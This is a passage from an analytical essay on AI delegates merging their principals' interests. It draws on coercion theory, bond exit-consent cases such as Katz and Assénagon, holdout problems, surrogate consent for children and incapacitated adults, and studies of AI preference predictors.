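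Joining leaves her 5 worse off if exactly five of the others join and 15 better off if six or more do. If she doesn't know what they will do, she should therefore join if the chance of six or more is over a third of the chance of exactly five. An independent 30% chance of each of the others joining is enough, since the chance of six or more is then about 2.5% and the chance of exactly five is about 7.4%.

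Ten loyal delegates could each make this calculation, join, and together leave every principal with 45 instead of 50. Each could truthfully report that its principal got 15 more by joining than she would have by refusing. A loyal delegate should also tell its principal that she would have had 50 without the merger.

Investors who lend to the same company face similar pressure. An article by the barristers' chambers XXIV Old Buildings (2014) compares them to the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma, who can't communicate. In the standard version of that dilemma, talking wouldn't help, because each suspect does better by confessing whatever the other does. But talking would help the ten principals. Five of their delegates could take seconds to promise each other that they will refuse, and the merger then couldn't form. None of the five would gain by breaking the promise.

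A provider that wants the merger can pay some principals to join. The economists Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston analysed this tactic in *Naked Exclusion: Comment* (2000), using the example of a seller who signs customers to exclusive contracts so that a rival can't find enough buyers to enter the market. Each signature hurts the other customers, so the seller can afford to compensate a few and exploit the rest.

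Suppose a provider would earn 40 from merging the ten principals. It offers six of them 6 each if the merger forms. Those six would end up with 51 instead of 50, so they join even if they can all talk to each other. The other four then join without payment, because they would get 45 by joining and only 30 by refusing. The provider keeps 4 and the six gain 1 each, but the four lose 5 each, so the eleven parties together lose 10.

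Segal and Whinston found that approaching customers one at a time makes the tactic stronger. Suppose anyone who refuses gets no second chance. If the first four principals refused, the provider would need all of the remaining six and would pay them. The fourth can foresee this, so she joins for nothing rather than refuse and end up with 30. The same reasoning applies to the principals before her, so the provider may not have to pay anyone.

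### Bondholders who vote against those who refuse

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. A company in trouble may ask its bondholders to exchange their bonds for cash or new bonds worth less than it owes them. To pressure them, it can require everyone who accepts to vote to weaken the old bonds, which only those who refuse will still hold. Lawyers call this an exit consent.

In *Katz v. Oak Industries Inc.* (1986), Delaware Chancellor William Allen refused to stop such an exchange. Oak, an electronics company, had lost over $335 million in less than four years. Another company would invest $15 million if holders of at least 85% of Oak's debt accepted the exchange. Oak offered between $655 and $918 in cash for each $1,000 of debt, apparently above the market price. Anyone who accepted had to vote to remove the bonds' financial covenants, which protect lenders by restricting what the borrower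 does. Katz, a bondholder, argued that no rational holder could refuse.

Allen assumed that Katz was right about the pressure, but thought that calling it "coercion" did not settle the case. Parents who threaten to withhold a child's allowance and employers who dock pay for absence also coerce people, so a judge needs a norm that makes the pressure wrongful. For Oak that norm came from contract law, because a company owes its bondholders what it has promised them, not a fiduciary's loyalty. Allen asked whether the people who negotiated the bonds would clearly have banned the exchange if they had thought of it. He found no sign that they would have, and noted that Oak had made the same offer to every holder of each type of bond.

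He added that the offer would succeed mainly because of its price, since nobody would accept a tenth of the market value. That is plausible when those who refuse still have a valid claim to repayment, but less convincing for the ten principals, who accept 45 instead of 50 because refusing could leave them with 30.

Mr Justice Briggs (2012) ruled against an exit consent in the London case *Assénagon Asset Management S.A. v Irish Bank Resolution Corporation Limited*. Anglo Irish Bank, which the Irish state had taken over in the financial crisis, offered 20 cents of new notes for each euro of certain old ones. Holders who accepted had to vote to let the bank buy back all the remaining old notes for one cent per €1,000. They had to accept four days before the vote, so nobody could change their mind after seeing the result. More than 90% accepted. Assénagon, a fund manager, refused and received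 €170 for notes with a face value of about €17 million. It would have got about €3.4 million in new notes by accepting.

Briggs ruled for Assénagon because the contract barred votes on notes held for the bank's benefit. He also held that the majority had abused its power. A majority may bind a minority only in good faith and for the benefit of the whole class, but this vote gave the noteholders nothing, and he called it "a coercive threat which the issuer invites the majority to levy against the minority".

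The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Katz complained about the company, while Assénagon complained about the other noteholders' votes. The Anglo Irish amendments also wiped out nearly the whole debt, rather than removing protections as Oak's did. Briggs also distinguished *Azevedo v Imcopa*, a case from earlier that year in which a company openly paid noteholders who voted to postpone interest. The postponement could have helped every noteholder by keeping the company in business, and those who voted no kept the same notes as everyone else.

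Courts in both countries have since allowed some pressure. *Court of Chancery Defines Coercion*, by the law firm Morris James, reports a 2007 Delaware case in which the court let a company ask preferred shareholders to give up protections because the restructuring made economic sense. vLex's *Myers v Kestrel* describes an English case in which the judge declined to apply the doctrine of minority oppression.

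A provider bound only by its consumer terms is much like Oak. Members of a coalition who can change its rules are more like Anglo Irish's noteholders. If 400 of the 500 neighbours leave to merge with the port company, *Katz* suggests that the company is allowed to pay them to do so, but *Assénagon* suggests that they are not allowed to vote, as they leave, to give the company the flood pumps that protect all 500 houses.

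### When an offer coerces

In his essay *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick separates threats from offers by comparing each proposal with the normal and expected course of events. A threat makes refusing worse than this baseline, and an offer makes accepting better. But "expected" can mean either what is likely or what morality requires. Nozick imagines an owner who beats his slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does what he wants. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick calls it a threat because he thinks that when the two baselines differ, the proposal should normally be judged against the one the slave would prefer.

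In a book also called *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer argues that coercion requires a wrongful proposal, one that would leave the person worse off than she is entitled to be, and no reasonable alternative to accepting it. A patient who will die unless a surgeon amputates her leg has no reasonable alternative, but her consent is valid because the surgeon isn't threatening her. Like Allen, Wertheimer relies on a norm to decide whether pressure is coercive.

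Suppose a merger gives its members 60 and leaves holdouts at 50. On both accounts, the proposed merger is an offer as long as the holdouts had no right to the extra 10. Neighbours who buy electricity together don't coerce a household that stays with its old supplier. The case would be different if their joint agent gained control of the only power line, because the household might have a right to use the line on fair terms.

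The merger that leaves holdouts with 30 is harder to judge. Compared with the original 50, it looks like a threat. But if six people have already joined, a seventh who refuses can expect only 30, so the six could present 45 as a generous offer. They would then benefit from a baseline they had lowered themselves, much as the slave's owner does.

For Wertheimer, it matters whether she was entitled to the 50, which depends on how the merger makes her lose the other 20. She could lose it because her allies stop paying part of her lawyer's bill, which they were free to do. But the joint agent would wrong her if she lost the same amount because it filed baseless objections to her building work until she joined, or used secrets that her delegate revealed in the negotiations.

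Ana's own delegate may still be able to rely on her consent even if the coalition has coerced her and can't. Like the surgeon, the delegate did not create the danger, and 45 is better for Ana than 30. The delegate should keep a record of the pressure so that she can challenge the merger later. A provider can't use this defence if it runs her delegate and also organised the coalition.

### Protecting people who refuse

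Assénagon's barrister conceded that an offer like the bank's would be hard to criticise if holders could still accept it after the vote. Letting the ten principals join after the merger went ahead would likewise remove the pressure on them, because each could wait, keeping 50 if the merger failed and joining for 45 if it went ahead. A merger worth 60 to each member could still form, because the sixth principal to sign would raise her own result from 50 to 60.

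The right to join late needs a deadline, perhaps a month, or people would wait to see who had won a bet like the one on the weather. Joining late also doesn't help anyone who objects to the terms themselves, such as Ana, who would still have to give up the wetland.

Another remedy is to separate the vote on the merger from the decision to join. Each principal would say whether the merger should go ahead and whether she wants to be a member if it does. All ten could vote against the merger while asking to be included if it passed. The merger would then fail, and none of them would have risked ending up with 30. The legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk proposed a similar ballot for takeovers in 1985.

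Delaware courts have accepted a combination of these two remedies when a controlling shareholder offers to buy out the others. The offer is not coercive if it can proceed only when most of the other shareholders approve and the buyer promises to buy out the rest on the same terms. In 2002 Unocal tried to buy out the minority shareholders of a company it controlled. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the judge, Leo Strine, followed this line of cases despite doubting that such offers deserved gentler treatment than mergers. He blocked Unocal's offer, partly because he found it coercive.

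A separate vote would still let a majority that gained a little outvote a minority that lost a lot, as the 300 neighbours could outvote the other 200. The coalition could deny a vote to anyone who received a side payment, such as the six principals the provider paid, but not to people who gained only from the merger.

A protected fallback would help here. The coalition would guarantee every holdout the 50 she would have had without the merger, much as a company pays a dissenting shareholder the appraised value of her shares. Suppose that, before any compensation, each member gets 55 and each holdout gets 30. With nine members and one holdout, the members gain 45 in total and can pay the holdout the 20 she lost. With six members and four holdouts, the members gain 30 but would owe 80, so they can't afford to go ahead. In this example, the guarantee blocks a merger only when the holdouts would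 lose more in total than the members would gain.

The guarantee should not cover every loss, though. If a household's electricity costs $30 more a year because its neighbours have left its supplier, compensating it would in effect give it a right to their business. The coalition could compensate holdouts for any harm the joint agent does to them, but not for help or business that its members withdraw.

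### Holdouts who exploit their protection

Protecting those who refuse can also give people a reason to refuse a good deal. *Restructuring, exit consent and the limits of majority power* (Corporate Law and Governance, 2012) explains that companies use exit consents mainly to deal with holdouts. For example, a company owes ten lenders 10 each. It is worth 60 if it survives and 40 if it closes, in which case each lender gets 4. It asks them all to accept 5, but anyone who refuses may still claim the full 10. The company can afford two holdouts, since eight payments of 5 and two of 10 add up to 60, but a third would ruin it. Every lender would like to be one of the two, so too many may refuse, and the company may close and leave each of them with 4.

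The problem comes from protecting what each lender was owed. If the law guaranteed a holdout only the 4 she would have received without a deal, she would be better off accepting 5. A fallback for holdouts from a merger should likewise guarantee only what they would have had if nobody had merged.

Unocal's directors at first gave shareholders too strong a reason to hold out. They promised to pay $72 a share, but only for the shares left over after Mesa had bought its 64 million at $54. Every shareholder would rather have sold to Unocal, but if all of them had waited, Mesa would have bought nothing and Unocal would have owed them nothing. After shareholders worried that neither side would buy their shares, the directors agreed to buy 50 million shares whether or not Mesa bought its 64 million.

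A holdout has the most power when a deal requires everyone's agreement, as the settlement with 154 claimants did. If a merger worth 60 to each member requires only six of the ten principals, the others can go ahead without her. A guarantee of 50 then gives her no reason to refuse, since she would get 60 by joining.

A lower threshold doesn't help when one person owns something the merger can't do without. A speculator might buy a strip of shore only to sell it to the port company at a very high price, and he could give the same reasons as Ana for refusing to join. If the coalition could buy out any holdout at an independent valuation, it could stop the speculator, but it could also take Ana's wetland. It could instead exempt anyone who signs a binding promise never to let the port company build on the land. Ana would sign, but if the speculator signed, he would lose the sale he was waiting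 for.

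## People who cannot consent

Unlike Ana, some principals can't read an offer and refuse it. They include adults with severe dementia, children who haven't been born yet, and Ana's eight-year-old niece Mia, who owns a field beside the wetland through a family trust. If a delegate for one of them is to merge, a surrogate, meaning a person or body that decides on the principal's behalf, has to agree. Courts use two standards for what a surrogate should decide.

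### Best interests and substituted judgment

Under the best-interests standard, a surrogate chooses whatever is best for the person, while under substituted judgment, the surrogate chooses what the person would have chosen if able. The results can differ when a choice would benefit someone else. In *Strunk v. Strunk* (1969), the Court of Appeals of Kentucky cited an English case from 1840 about the Earl of Carysfort, who had lost his mental capacity. The Lord Chancellor granted a pension to the earl's old servant because he was satisfied that the earl would have approved. The earl gained nothing, so a surrogate bound by best interests could hardly have justified the pension.

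A joint agent also gives up some of one principal's interests for another's benefit. The substituted judgment standard could permit this for someone who had always been generous to her neighbours. The best interests standard could permit it only if the merger as a whole was good for her.

In *Curran v. Bosze* (1990), the Illinois Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence for substituted judgment. Under that ruling, a surrogate looks first for anything the person said about the decision before she lost capacity, and failing that, for her moral and religious views and her goals in life. Ana's promise to her father would be strong evidence if she lost her memory, but Mia is too young to have left much evidence of either kind.

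### A kidney and some bone marrow

Jerry Strunk was 27 and lived in a state institution in Kentucky, with a mental age of about six. His brother Tommy was dying of kidney disease, and doctors had found no other relative who was an acceptable donor. Their mother asked the courts to let surgeons give Tommy one of Jerry's kidneys. The Court of Appeals of Kentucky agreed by four votes to three. The majority discussed substituted judgment at length, but it relied on a finding that Jerry would benefit, because he depended on Tommy emotionally and losing him would hurt Jerry more than losing a kidney. Judge Steinfeld, dissenting, doubted that a death has much effect on someone with the mind of a six-year-old, and wanted conclusive proof of a significant benefit to Jerry.

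In *Curran*, a father wanted doctors to test his twins, aged three and a half, as bone marrow donors for his 12-year-old son Jean Pierre, who had leukaemia. The twins lived with their mother, who refused. They had met their half-brother twice, for about two hours each time. The Illinois Supreme Court would not use substituted judgment, because nobody can discover the settled values of a child that young. It held that a parent may consent to such a donation only if it is in the donor's own best interests. The parent must know the risks, the donor's caretaker must be there to support the donor, and the donor must already be close to the sibling. The court refused the father's request, and Jean Pierre died that November.

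The Illinois judges concluded that earlier courts had also allowed donations only when the donor would benefit, even if they called their reasoning substituted judgment. A joint agent would instead weigh the donor's loss against the recipient's gain. The main danger to a twin was a life-threatening complication from the anaesthetic, with a chance of 1 in 10,000. If every such complication were fatal and the transplant had only a 5% chance of saving Jean Pierre, his gain would be 500 times the twin's loss. An agent maximising a weighted sum of their chances of survival would then take the marrow unless it weighted the twin's survival more than 500 times as heavily as Jean Pierre's.

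Arthur Kohrman, a paediatrician who testified in the case, objected to this comparison because he thought that measuring one child's benefit against another's risk would lead to judgments about how much each child is worth. A defender of the weighted sum could answer that refusing also harms someone. But a surrogate who follows *Curran* can't use Jean Pierre's gain as a reason, so he could accept a merger for Mia only if its terms were good for her.

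*Strunk* leaves more room for mergers within a close family. Jerry's surrogate could count Tommy's survival as a benefit to Jerry because Jerry cared about it. Mia's surrogate might likewise let a joint agent spend some of her money on her brother's wheelchair, but the surrogate would have no such reason to let the agent subsidise Ben's harbour.

### Deals that need a judge's approval

Under the English court rule *Compromise etc. by or on behalf of a child or protected party* (2023), a settlement of a child's legal claim is not valid until a court approves it, even if her family agrees to it. The same applies to an adult who lacks the capacity to conduct a lawsuit. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Case* reports that a judge explained the rule as protecting such people from the other side, from themselves and from their own lawyers. In a merger, Mia's delegate would be in the same position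 as those lawyers.

Sometimes nobody notices that a party lacks capacity. In *Dunhill v Burgin* (2014), the UK Supreme Court invalidated a settlement that a woman with a head injury had made in 2003. She had settled her accident claim for £12,500 without court approval because everyone assumed she could decide for herself. A merger with someone whose dementia had gone undetected could also be held invalid years later, so Ben would also benefit from an early capacity check. A delegate that talks to its principal every day might be the first to notice signs of incapacity.

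Trust law has the closest legal procedure to agreeing to a merger on someone's behalf. If all the beneficiaries of an English trust are capable adults, they can agree to change its terms. Under the *Variation of Trusts Act 1958*, a judge can consent for children, adults without capacity and people not yet born. With one narrow exception, the change must benefit each person for whom the judge consents.

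A gain to the family as a whole is not normally enough, as the High Court's *Swan & Ors v Gibbs & Ors* (2020) explains. James Cayzer-Colvin, aged 55, and his two adult daughters wanted to extend some family trusts for up to 125 years and give up their rights to receive the capital outright. Any third child he had would lose a similar right. The judge had to assume that this child would be born, however unlikely. He approved the plan partly because other changes to the trusts would help the child, and partly because James and his daughters were accepting the same loss.

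A better expected result may not be enough either. In the 1964 case *Re Van Gruisen's Will Trusts*, the judge said that even if the actuaries' figures favoured the children, he had to ask whether a competent and reasonable person would accept the bargain. Mia's surrogate could therefore turn down the coin toss between (90, 40) and (40, 90), even though it has a higher expected value than the contract.

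Benefits can also be non-financial. According to All About Estates' *Lord Denning*, Mr Weston had set up two trusts for his sons in 1964 and moved to Jersey after Britain introduced a capital gains tax. He asked the court to let the trusts move too. *Re Weston's Settlement Trusts* records that Denning refused in 1968 because he thought it would not be good for children to be uprooted from England just to avoid tax. A judge who took this approach could refuse a merger that made Mia rich but destroyed the place where she had grown up. But Denning was also imposing his own opinion of England on a family that preferred Jersey. A surrogate who weighs non-financial benefits needs to know what the child's life is like.

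Judges check much less when an agent already has the power to make a decision. In the High Court's *SwissIndependent Trustees SA v Robert Sofer & Ors* (2024), a trustee wanted to wind up a family's trusts and pay the remaining A$7.5 million or so to the adults, leaving nothing for children and unborn descendants. The trust documents already allowed this, so the judge mainly considered whether a reasonable trustee could have reached the decision without a conflict of interest. He approved it and wrote out his reasons for the children to read later. If a merger gave a joint agent similar discretion over Mia's field, a court might check little more than that the agent's decision was reasonable and free of conflict. Her surrogate would have to obtain a guaranteed minimum for her, or a ban on selling the field, before agreeing to the merger.

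### Relatives with the same interest

American trust law offers a cheaper alternative to going to court. Section 304 of the Uniform Trust Code, which Maine adopted as *Representation by person having substantially identical interest*, lets a beneficiary represent and bind a child, an unborn person or an adult without capacity. The two must have substantially identical interests in the question at hand, and the representation is valid only to the extent that they have no conflict of interest. Delaware has a similar rule for parents of unborn beneficiaries, according to Counsel Stack.

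Suppose Mia's trust also benefits an adult cousin, and both will receive equal shares when she turns 25. The cousin could consent for both of them to hiring a cheaper manager. But if he needed cash and wanted to sell the field to Ben this year, he could not consent for Mia, because she might want to live there. The rule applies to one question at a time, so it could cover a merger to buy electricity for the trust's buildings but not an open-ended merger, because nobody can know that two people will have identical interests in every decision a joint agent will face.

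### How accurately surrogates guess

For adults who once had capacity, much depends on how well a surrogate can tell what they would have wanted. The best-known review, by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Their 2007 paper, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, explains that patients said whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in imagined situations, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers.

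The surrogates were right 68% of the time, and did no better when the patient had chosen them or discussed her wishes with them beforehand, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) includes a study of 50 pairs in which discussion was associated with a large improvement. Across the studies in that review, surrogates' accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

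Surrogates can be right about most patients and still miss the few whose wishes are unusual. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 surrogates predicted whether a patient would accept a standard drug after a stroke, and 96% were right. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused. Ana's refusal to trade the wetland at any price is also unusual, so a surrogate who relied on what most people want would probably miss it.

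Surrogates may also decide partly by their own wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. The researchers suspect that some errors arise because partners differ in how much risk they will take. A cautious husband might refuse a merger that his wife would have accepted.

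### Predicting preferences with AI

Shalowitz and colleagues proposed a statistical alternative, predicting a patient's choice from what similar people say they want. In an early test, they used the single rule of treating any patient with at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate. The rule and the patients' surrogates each predicted patients' choices correctly about 78% of the time.

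Nathaniel Sharadin objected in *Patient Preference Predictors and the Problem of Naked Statistical Evidence* (2018) that what most similar people want may be the wrong kind of evidence about what a particular patient wants. Even an accurate statistic leaves out her own reasons. To try to address this concern, Brian Earp and colleagues suggested in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) training a language model on the patient's own writing, such as emails and social media posts. A personal delegate would already have most of this material. But people write emails to please their employer or end an argument, and may say little in them about how they want to die or what they would never sell.

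Tests so far give mixed results. In *Incorporating Patient Values in Large Language Model Recommendations for Surrogate and Proxy Decisions*, Nolan and colleagues (2024) invented 50 patients and gave language models a description of each one's values. Three experts rated the models' advice 3.92 out of 5 for being medically reasonable, but only 3.58 for reflecting the patient's values.

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model answer a social survey as each person would. The model matched about 69% of their answers. For comparison, the same people matched 81% of their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), by Peng and colleagues, had less encouraging results. Across 19 new studies, the correlation between people's answers and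 those of their AI counterparts averaged only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. Detailed personal data helped the models rank people against each other but barely helped them predict anyone's exact answer.

The results of these three projects suggest caution about treating an AI system's prediction as consent to a merger. However, none of the projects involved predicting real decisions for people who had lost capacity, and newer models may do better.

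Surrogates have concerns besides accuracy. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022) reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Twenty-one supported the idea of such a predictor. The other five would not use one, because they decided by the patient's best interests rather than by what she would have wanted. Many wanted surrogates to keep control over how decisions are made. Some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minority groups. A provider that earned fees from mergers would likewise have a financial reason to prefer a predictor that often predicted consent.

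### Will and preferences

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) challenges the practice of deciding for disabled adults. It recognises their legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else, and requires states to give them the support they need to use it. *General Comment No. 1* (2014), from the committee that monitors the convention, went further and called on states to replace surrogate decision-making with supported decision-making, in which helpers explain the choice and the person makes it. If significant efforts fail to establish what the person wants, the helpers should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences, rather than her best interests.

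Not all governments have accepted this. When Canada and Australia ratified the convention, they declared that they understood it to allow surrogates in some circumstances, and the United States has never ratified it. The psychiatrist George Szmukler (2017) pointed out that a person's will and her preferences can conflict. If Ana developed dementia, she might ask for the harbour because she liked the lights of the boats, despite a lifelong commitment to the wetland. Dworkin and Dresser disagreed about much the same conflict in living wills.

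For children, the convention makes the child's best interests a primary consideration. The committee's approach is more useful for someone like Jerry Strunk, whose speech was hard for strangers to understand. A delegate that had learned his way of speaking could explain a choice with pictures, ask again on another day and check whether his answer stayed the same. Safeguards under Article 12 must be free of conflicts of interest and undue influence. A joint agent that counted Ben's interests could not meet that condition when helping Jerry decide whether to stay in the merger.

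### A delegate as its own principal's surrogate

At common law, an agent's authority ends when the principal loses capacity, which is why people sign durable powers of attorney. Ana's delegate would therefore need her advance authorisation to keep acting for her if she lost capacity, even though it would have years of her messages and decisions to guide it. A general authorisation should not cover merging.

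Even then, the delegate should not both propose a merger and consent to it. In the 2011 English case *Wright v Gater*, a three-year-old, Rory Greenstreet, had inherited about £520,000. His mother asked the court to change the terms on which he would receive it, and she was also supposed to protect his interests in the case. According to Law Journals, the judge held that she could not both promote the change and scrutinise it independently for Rory.

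An AI delegate would use the same model of Ana to choose a merger and to predict whether she would accept it. If it overestimated how much she cared about money, it would propose a merger that paid well and then predict that she would accept. The prediction would repeat the original error, so it would add almost no protection.

A better surrogate would be a person Ana had named, with access to the delegate's records and a prediction from a rival's model. If the two AI systems disagreed, the surrogate would know where to look more closely. For a small matter, such as renewing an electricity contract she had already approved, the delegate could act alone.

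### Leaving at eighteen

The plan for Rory would have saved £89,000 in inheritance tax straight away, but it would have kept the money from him until he was 30. The judge rejected it, partly out of respect for Rory's autonomy as a young adult, and approved a revised plan that would give him the income at 18, a tenth of the capital at 21 and the rest at 25.

A merger that a surrogate accepts for Mia should likewise end when she turns 18, unless she chooses to renew it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) that adults should keep certain choices open until a child can make them herself. Critics reply that every upbringing closes off some possibilities, and a surrogate who refuses a good merger also closes one off. But dredging a field closes off far more than sharing a budget does. The surrogate could let the joint agent manage Mia's money and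 rent out the field, but forbid it to sell or dredge the land until she can decide.

When she leaves, she should get her share of whatever the pooled budget then holds, even if that is less than her trust put in, because Ben would otherwise have to cover her losses. Her surrogate should therefore limit how much of her money the joint agent can risk.

A girl who has asked the joint agent for advice since she was eight may find it hard to imagine doing without it. Before she decides whether to stay with it, she could spend a few months with a delegate that works only for her. Adults who will never regain capacity will not get to make that decision, so someone independent would have to review their mergers regularly.

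### The cost of keeping people out

A ban on merging for anyone who can't consent would be easy to enforce, but it would hurt some of the people it was meant to protect. A man with dementia whose neighbours buy electricity together would keep paying full price. If a merger leaves holdouts worse off, a surrogate who has to refuse it leaves his ward worse off too. In the example of the ten principals who would all rather not merge, one person barred from merging would fall from 50 to 30 if the other nine merged.

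Barring five of the ten would prevent that merger, so a ban can protect people when it covers enough of them. A guaranteed fallback for holdouts would also protect the one person, while still letting her join a good merger.

A harbour built now will still be there when future residents are born, so leaving them out would not protect them. In *Swan*, one of the trustees examined the plan on behalf of the unborn, with his own barrister. Ana and Ben's delegates could likewise appoint a separate delegate to speak for future residents. Deciding how much weight those residents should have is much harder. If each counted as much as Ana, a few centuries of residents would outweigh everyone living there today, but if they had no weight, the joint agent could drain the wetland for a ten-year gain.
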